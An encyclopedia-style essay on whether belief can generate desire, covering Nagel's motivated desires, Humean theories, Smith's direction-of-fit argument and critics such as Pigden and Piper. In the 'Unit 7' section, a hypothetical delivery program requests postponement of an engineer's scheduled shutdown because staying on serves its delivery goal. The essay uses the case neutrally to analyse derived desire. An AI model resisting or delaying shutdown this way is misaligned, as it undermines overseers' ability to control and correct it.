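# Motivated and unmotivated desires: whether belief can generate desire

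## Two ways of coming to want something

In the philosophy of mind and action, an unmotivated desire is one that simply arises, such as thirst. A motivated desire is one that a person reaches by reasoning, such as the desire to put a coin in a drinks machine. The philosopher Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he argued that reason can require people to care about others and about their own future. Philosophers still use the terms in a wider dispute over whether a belief can produce a desire without the help of an earlier desire.

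Someone in a railway station may want to put coins into a slot only because she is thirsty and believes that the machine will give her a drink. Nagel thought this explanation incomplete. In a passage quoted in Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* (2023), he points out that thirst alone can't move someone to do this, since she must also understand money and how the machine works. Even when we add that understanding, we still need to explain how it combines with thirst to produce the action. Finlay also questions whether thirst is a desire to drink at all. It may be a dry throat plus a desire for the dryness to go away, in which case drinking is already a means to relieving the dryness.

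### Desire, belief and the choice of means

"Desire" in this debate covers any state of wanting something, however weak or unemotional, such as wanting the window shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts with the example of a woman who wants tea. She will tend to make some, she will find the thought of it pleasant and its absence unpleasant, her mind will keep returning to it, and tea will seem to her a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Other theories are based on pleasure, on the appearance of goodness, or on the way a desire keeps directing attention to reasons in its favour. Timothy Schroeder argues that a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing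 to drive reward-based learning. On his theory, a creature that can neither move nor feel could still have desires. On holistic theories, a state is a desire if it has enough of the usual features.

The choice between these theories rarely matters for people, because in people the features mostly occur together, but it matters a good deal for anything that has only some of the features.

Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit. A belief presents the world as being a certain way, so if someone believes there is a coin in her pocket and the pocket is empty, she should change the belief. If she instead wants a coin in the empty pocket, the desire inclines her to put one there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands, but reports no consensus on what the comparison literally amounts to.

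The belief that links the coin to the drink is a means-end belief, which is a belief that doing or having one thing would help bring about another. An act can help bring about an end in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts an act as a means if it causes the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, or if it makes up part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. Registering for a conference is a means to attending because it meets a precondition. Vaccination can be a means to finishing the school year because it prevents an illness that might get in the way. A means need not be certain to work, so putting in the coin is a means to getting the drink even though the machine might jam.

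Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a standard rule for choosing among uncertain means. For each act, take every outcome that might follow, multiply its value by its probability given that act, and add up the results:

EV(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

The rule then selects the act with the highest total, which is called the act's expected value. Suppose the thirsty traveller assigns a value of 9 to having the drink and being one coin poorer, −1 to losing the coin and getting nothing, and 0 to walking past, still thirsty but with the coin. If she thinks the machine works four times in five, inserting the coin has an expected value of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and she should insert it. If she thinks it works only one time in twenty, the expected value is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.5, and she should walk on.

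Many philosophers give roughly the same account of ordinary motivation. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, holds that a person's motivation to act increases with the strength of her desire and with how likely she thinks the act is to satisfy it. This calculation needs values only for outcomes, so it does not include the traveller's wish to insert the coin as a separate quantity. One can accept the calculation without deciding whether she has that wish in addition to her wish for the drink.

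### Where a desire comes from and what it is for

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something because one believes it serves something else one wants. *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox 2020) quotes the classic illustration, from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. If a man is asked why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further answer. Cox recommends a neutral definition, on which an instrumental desire is one that another desire and a means-end belief rationally explain. A desire can also be both intrinsic and instrumental. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise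 sleep badly.

Nagel's distinction between "motivated" and "unmotivated" desires concerns how a desire came about, while the distinction between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" desires concerns what the person wants the thing for, so the two need not divide desires in the same way. They are easy to confuse because the desire for the coin is both motivated and instrumental, and the desire for relief from thirst is both unmotivated and intrinsic.

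Some desires have a history that involves no reasoning. Schroeder suggests that a baby whose mother's presence regularly comes before a full stomach and a dry bottom will, through reward learning, come to want her presence for its own sake. The baby was not born with this intrinsic desire, but it is still unmotivated in Nagel's sense because the baby did not reason its way to it. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, unmotivated desires assail us and have causes, as lack of food causes hunger, but no thinking leads up to them. By contrast, the wish to go shopping is motivated when it follows from hunger and the belief that there is no food in the house.

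The word "instrumental" fits some motivated desires poorly. In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden imagines someone who wants a good time tonight and concludes that she wants to go to the cinema. Seeing the film would be the good time, not a step toward it as the coin is toward the drink. (The film still counts as a means if "means" is used broadly to include parts of an end, so the label matters little.) Pigden also notes that one deliberation may start where another ends. The person may want a good time because she wants to shake off a bad mood, and after choosing the cinema she still has to decide which film to see. A desire can therefore be unmotivated relative to one train of thought and motivated relative to another.

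Philosophers disagree about desires that are both motivated and intrinsic. A woman might read about a famine, think about it for some days, conclude that she has reason to help, and then want the people there to be fed, for their sake. Her desire is motivated because she reached it by reasoning, and intrinsic because she does not want their relief as a means to anything else. The dispute is over whether her reasoning created the desire or only directed a concern for others that she already had.

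Nagel's terminology does not settle this. In Piper's reading, an earlier desire can produce a motivated one, as when wanting to go to law school leads someone to want to sit the entrance test. A belief or judgement reached by deliberating can also produce one. Nagel wrote that the issue is "whether another desire always lies behind the motivated one". Calling the woman's desire motivated means only that reasoning led to it, which both sides can accept.

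### Three questions in one

"Can belief generate desire?" mixes together at least three questions, and an answer to any one of them leaves the others open.

One question is whether action requires a desire. Sinhababu says that it requires a desire and a means-end belief, and nothing else. Some philosophers disagree because they think certain beliefs, especially moral ones, can move people to act without a desire. The question is interesting only if "desire" means more than "whatever moves a person to act", since in that thin sense every action involves a desire by definition. Critics have accused defenders of the claim of relying on the thin sense to make a much stronger thesis seem plausible. Sinhababu responds by tying desire to pleasure and attention as well as to action.

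A separate question is whether belief alone can create a desire. Sinhababu holds that reasoning can change what a person desires only if a desire is among its premises. This claim and the claim that action requires a desire together make up the Humean theory of motivation, named after Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. Hume's slogan requires both claims because, as Sinhababu remarks, reason would look more like the master if it could produce new desires without starting from an existing one.

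One can accept the Humean claim that action needs a desire and still hold that a belief can produce that desire. A summary on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, gives the example of someone who comes to believe that she is morally obliged to give 200 dollars to Oxfam. On the view it describes, the belief directly produces a desire to give, which leads her to act, even though she had no prior wish to do whatever morality demands.

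Everyone agrees that the traveller who wants a drink, and who learns how the machine works, can then be said to want to put a coin in it. The third question is whether she has acquired a second desire. On the constitutive view, wanting to insert the coin is just wanting the drink and having the means-end belief, suitably combined. On the separate-state view, it is a further state, which the desire for the drink and the belief usually cause, and which can outlast them.

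The views of the Australian philosopher Michael Smith show how freely the answers can be combined. He holds that action needs a desire. He also holds that when someone believes she would want a thing if she were rational, the belief tends to produce an intrinsic desire for it. Humeans like Sinhababu deny this. Smith is also the leading defender of the constitutive view, on which instrumental desires are, in words that Cox quotes, "nothing over and above" the desires and beliefs that explain them. So for Smith a belief can create a new desire in the contested moral cases, but it creates no further state in the everyday case of the coin, where a new desire seemed most obvious.

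### Unit 7

A simple imaginary machine brings these questions together without the complications of thirst or moral feeling. Unit 7 is a delivery program whose only goal is that a certain parcel arrives by noon. This goal is impersonal, meaning that one can state it without mentioning the program as "I", and delivery by another courier would satisfy it equally well. The program believes that Unit 7 must keep running if the parcel is to arrive in time. It also believes "I am Unit 7", which is a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is. "Believes" here can mean only that the program stores these things as true and that its choices depend on them.

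At eleven o'clock an engineer schedules a shutdown for half past. Unit 7 can let the shutdown go ahead or send a request to postpone it until the afternoon. It predicts that the parcel will probably sit in the depot if the shutdown happens, so it follows the expected-value rule and sends the request. When its battery runs low, it goes to charge for the same reason. The programmers gave no value to Unit 7's own operation. Unit 7 has to be running to make the delivery, and postponing the shutdown removes an obstacle to the delivery, so both are ordinary kinds of means.

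Unit 7 therefore tends to avoid being switched off. This report uses "derived survival state" for whatever underlies this tendency, whether or not it is a desire. The state may be a new first-person desire (a desire about oneself as oneself, "that I keep running"), or only the old goal about the parcel together with two beliefs. If desire requires a capacity for pleasure, a program without that capacity desires nothing, not even the parcel's arrival, but on the action-based theory the goal easily counts as a desire.

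Even if the derived survival state is a new desire, a Humean could accept the case, because Unit 7 had a goal before it had either belief, and the beliefs only connected that goal to the program's own operation. A case that challenged the Humean view would need a program that came to protect itself through its beliefs alone, with no earlier goal that its survival served.

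## Nagel's argument that a desire can be a by-product of reasoning

The traveller at the drinks machine was thirsty before she did any reasoning. Nagel was more interested in people who act without already having such a desire, and he looked first at prudence, which here means acting now for the sake of one's own future. Pigden quotes an example from the moral philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a man goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. He need not be hungry now, and he seems to have only a belief about tomorrow.

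A Humean will say that the man must also have a present desire not to be hungry tomorrow. If he didn't care about tomorrow, he wouldn't go to the shop, whatever he believed about it. Nagel agrees that the man has this desire but denies that it must have helped to get him to the shop. The man may have the desire only because his belief about tomorrow has already motivated him to go.

### The argument on pages 29 and 30

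Nagel called chapter V of *The Possibility of Altruism* "Desires", and the argument takes up about two paragraphs of it. Applied to the shopper, it has four steps:

1. The man goes shopping because he believes that this will keep him from being hungry tomorrow.
2. If someone acts because she believes the act will bring about an end, we can say that she wants the end. So the man wants not to be hungry tomorrow.
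3. Step 2 holds whatever it was that moved him, because it follows simply from his pursuing the end.
4. So a desire is present whenever someone acts for an end, but this doesn't tell us whether the desire did anything to produce the action.

In Nagel's words, the desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of the belief's power to move the shopper. It need not be a cause, or even a contributing influence. Nobody can win a race without having a victory, but the victory doesn't help the runner win, because having a victory is just having won. Nagel thinks the shopper's desire could be related to his shopping in the same way.

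He adds that whatever explains a motivated desire also explains the action. *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of Piper's book, applies this to the law-school candidate. Her wish to go to law school and her belief about the entrance test explain both why she wants to take the test and why she takes it, so her desire to take it adds nothing to the explanation. Unlike the candidate, the shopper may have no earlier desire, only his belief about tomorrow, and Nagel has to say whether that belief could be enough to explain his desire and his action.

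Nagel answers that if thoughts of future happiness can move people by themselves, those thoughts can also explain the desire for future happiness that we ascribe to the people they move. The four steps allow for this but give no reason to think that it happens. Nagel relies on his account of prudence in the following chapters to show that it does.

It is also unclear whether the by-product is a real mental state or only a way of describing someone. The comparison with a victory suggests that "he wants not to be hungry tomorrow" is only another way of saying that the thought of tomorrow has moved him. But on page 30, as Piper points out, Nagel also writes of desires that a person "necessarily experiences in acting", and people can experience only what exists. In 1991 he told Piper in a private communication that a motivated desire is sometimes a conscious state or event, though its force depends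 on the reasons behind it. If the desire is a real state, the reasoning might even produce the desire, which then produces the action. Nagel could then accept the Humean claim that action needs a desire and reject only the claim that belief can't create one. If "desire" is only a description, he rejects both claims, except in the thin sense in which every action involves a desire by definition. Piper thinks a third possibility, a desire that we consciously feel but that has no effects, is hard to understand.

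Nagel also compares practical reasoning with ordinary inference. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the market closes when it rains, will conclude that the market is closed. Her two beliefs are the material of the inference, but the rule that takes her from them to the conclusion is not a third belief. According to Piper, Nagel thought that desires often provide the material of practical reasoning in the same way, but that something other than a desire explains how the reasoning leads to action.

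### One person through time

Suppose it is January and a woman will spend June in Italy. Her trip will be a reason to speak Italian when she gets there. In Nagel's example, which Piper develops, it is also a reason to learn Italian now, and so to enrol in a class. Nagel calls such a reason timeless. It counts in favour of any act that would promote the end, as long as the act does not come after the end. A timeless reason gives someone a dated reason at a particular moment, such as her reason to enrol this week.

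Nagel then asks what it would be like to recognise only dated reasons. The woman would see a reason to speak Italian when June came, but in January she would see no reason to prepare, and in June she would see no reason to regret not having prepared. Piper reports that Nagel regards this as a radical dissociation from the other stages of one's life. A person who thinks of herself as lasting through time takes her life in June to be as much hers, and as real, as her life in January. When she judges "I have reason to enrol now", she also commits herself to a judgement without "now", that there is reason for her to enrol in the January before her trip. She could accept that second judgement at any date.

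Nagel says that the judgement that one has a reason to do something is enough to explain why one wants to do it. In a passage that Piper quotes, he adds that the desire "will form even if one does not know what time it is". On his account, the woman sees herself as one person through time, so her future interest counts as a reason now. She judges that she should enrol, and that judgement produces both the wish to enrol and the enrolling. The process does not start from a separate desire that her future should go well.

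Nagel supports this account by arguing that the alternative, on which only present desires give reasons, has absurd results, which MacIntosh (2001) lists in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*. On this theory, a woman who doesn't yet care about Italian may have no reason to study it, though she knows she will want to speak it. She may also have reason to prepare for something she expects to have reason not to do, or to bring about today what she expects to have reason to undo tomorrow.

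MacIntosh defends the desire theory by arguing that a rational person's present and future wants can't diverge as easily as this. Such a person should ask of each want whether keeping it would help to satisfy it. Usually it would, since the want leads her to pursue its object, and so it is rational to keep it. There are odd exceptions, such as a man who wants to be attractive to women and would be more attractive if he stopped wanting it. But in general the wants that a rational person acquires later will fit the ones she has now. This defence works best for changes that a person makes for reasons. A girl who hates her Italian lessons may correctly predict that at thirty she will want to know Italian, but growing up will cause that change, not an argument. MacIntosh replies that demands for more prudence than the desire theory supplies fail to respect the reasons that people have at the time.

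The expected-value rule does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains that one can apply the rule to a person's preferences when she decides, or to all the preferences she will have over her life. The second version makes prudence rational, but it leaves open what moves her to follow it. Piper observes that even Nagel's picture of a person through time is compatible with a Humean explanation. If the woman's interests in June are already her interests, she may have a present desire to look after interests that are both present and future. Both sides can describe her enrolling without contradiction, so it is not in itself evidence that belief alone moved her.

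Nagel intends his account of altruism to parallel his account of prudence, with other people in place of one's future self. He takes prudence first because, as Piper explains, I can act for your interests only if you already have some. Just as the prudent person sees the present as one of many equally real times, the altruist sees herself as one of many equally real people. If a wasp lands on your hamburger as you are about to bite, I feel that I have to stop you. On Nagel's view, I need no prior desire for your welfare, because your interest itself gives me a reason. Piper notes that a vivid sense of other people's troubles can also make someone want to be left alone, so seeing others as real does not guarantee helping them. Nagel concluded that acceptable reasons in this area must be reasons for everyone, though he later gave up that view.

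The parallel between prudence and altruism is a challenge for anyone who thinks reason requires one but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, for the question of why reason should require us to count our own future desires but not the desires of others. Nagel thinks we should count both. But someone who sees no reason to care about others could use the same parallel to conclude that reason does not require prudence either.

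### What Foot, McDowell and Dancy took from it

Foot endorsed the argument in 1972. In a passage that Pigden quotes, she says that "desire" in the shopping case indicates "a motivational direction and nothing more", and she concludes that such a desire can't be what gives the man his reason to shop. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she wrote that Nagel had demonstrated that prudence can motivate on its own, and she criticised philosophers who still insisted that explaining an action always requires a desire-like state. By then she was also applying the point to morality. Someone who does the right thing because she thinks it right does want to do it, but for Foot this only restates that she did it because she thought it right.

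Foot had not always extended Nagel's argument so far. In the 1970s she held that moral requirements are hypothetical, meaning that they give a person reasons only if she has suitable desires or interests. But Foot already agreed with Nagel that a man's view of what serves his interest can show why an action appeals to him, and that the desire we then ascribe to him is, in John McDowell's word, "consequential". McDowell argued in 1978 that a virtuous person's view of a situation can work in the same way. He claimed that nobody could fully share that view and see no reason to act, so moral requirements do not depend on what a person happens to want. Foot gave up her position partly because of this criticism. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends McDowell's conclusion and argues that moral reasons do not need further support from a Kantian theory of pure practical reason.

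In *Moral Reasons* (1993), the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy went much further, defending a "pure" theory on which no desire causes action. Nagel, Foot and McDowell had all allowed that some desires do, as thirst seems to. Nagel had argued that the desire for an end follows from a person's acting on a belief about how to reach it. Dancy applies the same reasoning to the desire to perform the act itself. If the shopper goes to the shop intentionally, it follows that he wants to go, so Dancy thinks this desire no more causes him to go than his desire for a full stomach tomorrow does.

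Pigden points out that there is little support for extending the argument to all desires. Dancy himself says he will never argue explicitly for the pure theory. He quotes Nagel's paragraph with approval, then argues that a theory with no causally active desires is better than a mixture. But even if the paragraph is sound, it shows only that some desires might be by-products. Thirst is a harder case, since people are often thirsty for an hour before they do anything about it, and during that hour there is no action from which the desire could follow.

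In later work Dancy argued that the reasons for which people act are not states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the idea with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. He weighs her supposed infidelity, not the fact that he believes in it. The entry reports that the older view, on which such reasons are mental states, now has only minority support. This does not establish the pure theory, because the entry also distinguishes the reason in the light of which someone acts from the reason that explains the action. One can agree that Othello was thinking about Desdemona and not about his own mind, and still hold that his desire to defend his honour helped cause the killing.

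### Pigden's reply about sons and parents

Pigden thinks that this argument rests on a mistake about conceptual truths. It is a conceptual truth that a son has, or has had, parents, so we can infer from "John is a son" that John had parents without investigating him. But nobody would conclude that his parents had no part in producing him. They were causes of his existence, and part of what we mean by "son" is someone who had such causes.

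The same could be true of desire. Suppose we grant Nagel's step 2, that whoever acts on a belief about how to reach an end must want the end. Nagel concludes that the desire may consist only in acting on the belief. Pigden replies that an action may instead count as done on such a belief only if a desire for the end also helped to produce it. In that case, saying that the man shopped because he believed it would keep him from being hungry already implies that a desire helped to move him.

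Both sides accept the logical connection, but it doesn't settle whether a desire is more like a victory or more like a parent. Nagel could settle this in his favour by adding that the desire that follows from the action is always non-causal. But then, as Pigden says, the added premise would establish his conclusion by itself, and the rest of the argument would be superfluous.

Pigden believes that desire is a causal concept. When a critic asked whether he had surveyed ordinary usage, he gave a questionnaire to 65 students at Oxford Brookes University in England and 74 at the University of Otago in New Zealand. In one question, Alice flips a switch, believing that it will turn on the light. About 89 per cent of the students at Otago and 72 per cent at Oxford Brookes agreed that a desire for the light caused her to flip it. In another, Khrushchev dances for Stalin because he believes that he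 will otherwise be arrested and perhaps shot. About 85 per cent in each place agreed that a desire not to be arrested and shot caused him to dance.

The third question was whether two traffic officers, one who takes a bribe and one who refuses, had each acted on the stronger of two desires, one for the money and one to do their duty. Agreement fell to 71 per cent at Otago and 66 per cent at Oxford Brookes. This question is closest to the moral cases that Nagel cares about, but the drop is hard to interpret because the question covered two people and the relative strength of their desires at once. The survey is fair evidence that many people think of desires as causes. It can't show that a desire is in fact among the causes when someone acts prudently or does her duty, and Pigden offers it only as evidence about the concept.

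### Whether a more modest conclusion is enough

Philosophers at the University of Reading, who heard an early version of Pigden's paper in 2006, suggested that he had attributed too ambitious an argument to Nagel. Perhaps Nagel was only answering a Humean who argues that acting for an end implies, by definition, desiring it, and who concludes that nobody could conceivably act without a desire that helps to cause the action. Nagel's reply would be that the implication shows that the agent has a desire, but not that the desire helps to cause the action. If so, he has blocked one argument for the Humean theory, and Humeans need a better one, such as Michael Smith's later defence based on direction of fit.

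This reading makes the passage more defensible, but Pigden doubts that it achieves even this much. The reply works only if "desire" is not a causal concept. If it is one, a conceptual guarantee that the man has a desire also guarantees that he has a cause of the relevant kind, just as a guarantee that John had parents guarantees that someone produced him.

Pigden himself accepts the modest conclusion, but for a different reason, since he rejects step 2. On his account, a desire underlies many dispositions. Someone who wants to whistle while he works will also be disposed to take out his chewing gum or remove a gag. But a person could conceivably take one step toward an end because she believes it leads there, yet not be disposed to take any other step or clear away any obstacle. Pigden thinks this would be psychologically weird and perhaps deeply irrational, but not a contradiction. So a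 belief could conceivably move someone who lacked the desire, and Nagel was wrong to concede that she must have it.

Nagel needs more than the conceptual possibility that a belief could generate a desire without help from an existing one. He wants to show that altruism is a requirement of reason, so that a callous person is making some kind of mistake. He also holds that a genuine reason must be able to move any rational person who recognises it. A man might know that he could relieve your pain by helping, and not care. If human beings can be moved only with the help of an existing desire, this knowledge can't move him, however clearly he thinks. Then, unless his callousness is itself a failure of reason, your pain gives him no reason to help, even if a differently built creature could have been moved by the same belief.

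Nagel therefore needs the stronger claim that beliefs can move people without a causally active desire behind them. Pages 29 and 30 do not establish it, though his account of persons through time might supply what is missing. Hurley (2007), in *Desire, Judgment, and Reason*, develops another option, which Nagel described early in his book but did not take. It accepts that all motivation involves desire but denies that desires are simply given before reasoning begins. If reason can assess even basic desires, the callous man may be at fault for not wanting to help, and Nagel does not need the argument that desires are by-products.

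### Piper's question about the moment of action

Piper is more sympathetic to Nagel's aims than Pigden is, and calls his book the unsurpassed modern classic of its kind. Her main objection is that Nagel removes desire as the cause of some actions without saying what takes its place. Tomorrow's hunger is a reason to go shopping at any time today, but the shopper leaves the house at ten past four. On Nagel's theory the reason is timeless, and Piper argues that a timeless reason can't explain why an act takes place at one moment and not at another. She also sees no way for reasons and principles, which are abstract, to make someone act.

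Seeing oneself as one person through time does not obviously help, since the man has presumably seen himself that way for years. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that Nagel never explains how such a self-conception, or the principles that express it, could cause someone to act at a particular time. Nagel also makes this harder to explain by rejecting, in the chapters on altruism, the assumption that "every motivation must conform to the model of an inner force" (quoted by Piper).

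Timing is a problem for Humeans too. A man may want all week not to go hungry but shop only on Thursday, and his standing desire doesn't explain why he shops that day any better than a standing reason does. The Humean will say that the man noticed on Thursday that his cupboard was empty. Nagel could say the same, and some of his phrases suggest this answer, since he describes altruism as behaviour motivated "merely by the belief that someone else will benefit or avoid harm by it".

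However, if a passing judgement that one has a reason is what moves people, then, as Piper notes, it will move them whether or not the judgement is a good one. A chain of idle associations might produce a desire just as effectively. Nagel wanted prudence and altruism to move us because they are rational, and a mere sequence of mental events does not guarantee that. The Humean can also ask why anyone thinks of herself as a single person through time. Unless reason requires it, perhaps she does so because she has an unmotivated desire to, in which case the process starts from a desire after all.

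Piper's remedy is to treat the reasoning itself as the missing event. She says Nagel should have held that "motivated desire" can name a particular episode of reasoning, which happens at a specific time and causes action because of its content. The man thinks of tomorrow and the empty cupboard, and the content of that thought causes him to go to the shop. But another man may have the same thought and stay at home, and a Humean will say that the two men differ in what they want.

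## The Humean case that belief needs a desire to work on

Two people can agree about all the facts and still act differently, because they want different things. For Hume, beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", so holding a belief never implies having a particular desire. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he described reason as the slave of the passions, and he counted desires among the passions.

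Hume thought that a belief represents something and is true if it represents it correctly, whereas a desire has no "representative quality" and so can't be false. He thought that when we call a desire unreasonable, we are really criticising a belief behind it. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, illustrates this with an example from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. A man wants a gin and tonic, and so he wants to drink from the glass in front of him, which contains gin mixed with petrol. We may say that he shouldn't want to drink from it, but we are criticising his belief about what is in the glass, not his desire for a gin and tonic.

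On this view, reasoning affects what people do only by showing them how to get things they already want. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, explains how Hume applied the view to ethics. Hume argued that moral judgements influence what people do and reason alone can't, so the rules of morality do not come from reason. Philosophers now call the general view Humean, although *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* argues that Hume himself was not offering a theory of the reasons for which people act.

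### Smith's argument from goals

Nagel would reply that Hume has only assumed that a belief can't move anyone by itself. The most influential attempt to prove this is Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). It concerns motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain why someone acted, whether or not they justify the action. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of someone standing on another person's foot. He has a good reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying may be that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts.

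Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out Smith's argument, which has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire. The first premise is plausible because we explain an action by saying what the person was trying to achieve. Nagel's shopper, for example, left the house so that he would not be hungry the next day. The second premise says that a goal sets a standard for how things are to be. If the shopper's cupboard is empty, the cupboard has to change to fit his goal. The third premise is the controversial one, because it implies that a belief can never set such a standard.

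In *Reason and Desire* Smith uses this argument against what Nagel says on page 29 of his book. Smith says that whatever motivates a desire must be a state in which the person has a goal, and that no belief is such a state. But he allows that a belief might explain a desire in some other way. When someone infers from the rain that the market is closed, her beliefs about the rain explain her conclusion, but they are not her motives for holding it. (We usually call a belief "motivated" when it is wishful thinking.) In the same way, the belief that she can help someone might lead a rational person to want to help. She would have reached this desire by reasoning, so it would still be a motivated desire in Nagel's sense.

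So even if Smith's argument succeeds, it shows only that action needs a desire, not where the desire has to come from, which was Nagel's question. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal, argued that Smith had neither identified the central issue between the two sides nor settled it for the Humeans.

### The shopper and the detective

Philosophers often explain direction of fit, on which Smith's last two premises rely, with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he should go back for the butter. But if the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record, and he should cross the word out. A desire is like the shopping list, which directs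 what the man buys, and a belief is like the detective's record, which describes what he buys.

Anscombe describes what counts as a mistake, which is a matter of how things ought to be, whereas Smith wants to describe how beliefs and desires actually behave. Let p be "there is milk in the fridge", and suppose someone opens the fridge and sees none. On Smith's account, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has "a perception with the content that not p". A desire that p tends to persist, and it disposes her to bring it about that p, for instance by buying milk. Smith adds that no single state could be both a belief and a desire that p, because it would tend both to disappear and to persist when she saw that there was no milk.

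Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that this test misclassifies many states. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would shake that belief. Some desires fail the test in the opposite way. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to do well, but she stops wanting this whenever she sees that they are losing, so by Smith's test her desire looks more like a belief.

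Smith could reply that a tendency may be present without showing itself. Sugar tends to dissolve in water, even though a lump will not dissolve in water already saturated with it. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, rejects this reply. His example is a teacher who draws two lines, measures them to make sure they are equal, and then adds the marks that make one look longer. The teacher still believes the lines are equal, and Law sees no reason to think that this belief has even a hidden tendency to disappear.

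Repairing the test by counting only perceptions that the person takes to be accurate would use the notion of belief to explain what a belief is, because to take a perception to be accurate is to believe something. Sobel and Copp think that every version of the test faces a dilemma. If the new state is a belief, the account is circular, and if it is a mere appearance, the person can dismiss it. They find that allowing any state with the content not-p fails too. Someone who intends to visit Paris may drop the intention when she comes to want not to go, so the test would wrongly count her intention as a belief.

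The circularity matters only if Smith is trying to say what beliefs and desires are. Sobel and Copp think he is, though they note that the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone reads him differently. If we already know which states are beliefs, we can still say that beliefs usually give way to contrary evidence and desires usually don't. But Smith's third premise needs more than "usually", because he wants to show that no belief could be what moves someone to act.

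### Attempts to save the third premise

One could return to Anscombe's version and say that beliefs *ought* to give way to the evidence, while desires need not. Sobel and Copp object that beliefs ought to follow the evidence because of what beliefs are, so there must already be some other difference between beliefs and desires. Law adds that a single state could answer both to the evidence, as beliefs do, and to moral or prudential standards, as desires do. Law compares this to being offered a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall. If you manage to believe it, the evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief, but the money gives you a reason to keep it.

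Critics have also objected that no single notion of fit supports every step of Smith's argument. The second premise sounds right if "must fit" means that a goal sets a standard for the world. But when Smith argues that one state can't have both directions of fit, he relies on how states tend to behave. If "must fit" means different things in the second and third premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

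Smith's argument against states that are both belief-like and desire-like has a gap even on his own definition, because such a state may have two contents. It can coherently respond to evidence about one thing and move a person toward another. In Bromwich's example, a person believes that adultery is wrong and would give up this belief if she found a decisive reason against it. The belief doesn't dispose her to make adultery wrong, but it may dispose her to be faithful.

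Smith also argues that such states are implausible because depression can remove people's motivation without changing their moral beliefs. Bromwich replies that he merely assumes the beliefs are unchanged, and she cites clinical studies in which depressed people had irrational thoughts and an unduly negative view of themselves and their future. But a depressed woman may think far too badly of herself and still believe that she ought to visit her mother. Depression therefore gives some support to the view that someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it. It doesn't show that a separate desire is involved whenever a healthy person acts on a moral belief.

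If these critics are right, Smith has not proved that every motivating state must be a desire. His first premise is unaffected, since knowing what is in a cupboard is still different from trying to fill it. Sobel and Copp think that beliefs and desires may differ in many ways, for example in how they affect a person's reasoning. But whether a desire is present every time someone acts becomes an empirical question about human psychology.

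The Humean case also needs a definition of desire that doesn't make the answer trivial. Hopes and wishes also seem to be states that the world must fit, so Smith replaces "desire" with the broader term "pro-attitude". Holton warns that this may only bring back the thin sense in which every action involves a desire by definition. He suggests that intentions might be a counterexample to the more interesting claim, because they seem able to move us but feel different from desires and are under our control in a way that desires aren't. Looking back on his book *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith remains convinced that Hume was right about the nature of motivation.

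### Sinhababu's two claims

Sinhababu defends a stronger theory than Smith's with a different sort of argument. He thinks we should accept it because it gives the simplest explanation of how human beings deliberate, feel and act. Like Pigden, he accepts that a belief could conceivably motivate someone without any desire, so he does not claim that his theory holds for every possible agent. But a theory that is true only of human beings is enough to threaten Nagel's conclusions, because those conclusions are about human beings.

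Sinhababu's first claim is that action requires a desire and no other mental state except a means-end belief. This rules out beliefs that move people without a desire. It also rules out theories on which action always needs a further state, such as an act of will beyond desire and belief. He leaves open whether the means-end belief is always necessary, since someone who wants to move her hand may simply move it, without relying on the belief that she can move her hand by moving it.

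His second claim, which he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. A belief *about* a desire would not be enough. This conflicts with Smith's view that people can come to want something by believing they would want it if they were rational. This conflict is why the philosopher May can list Smith with Nagel among the opponents of Humeanism, even though Smith calls himself a Humean.

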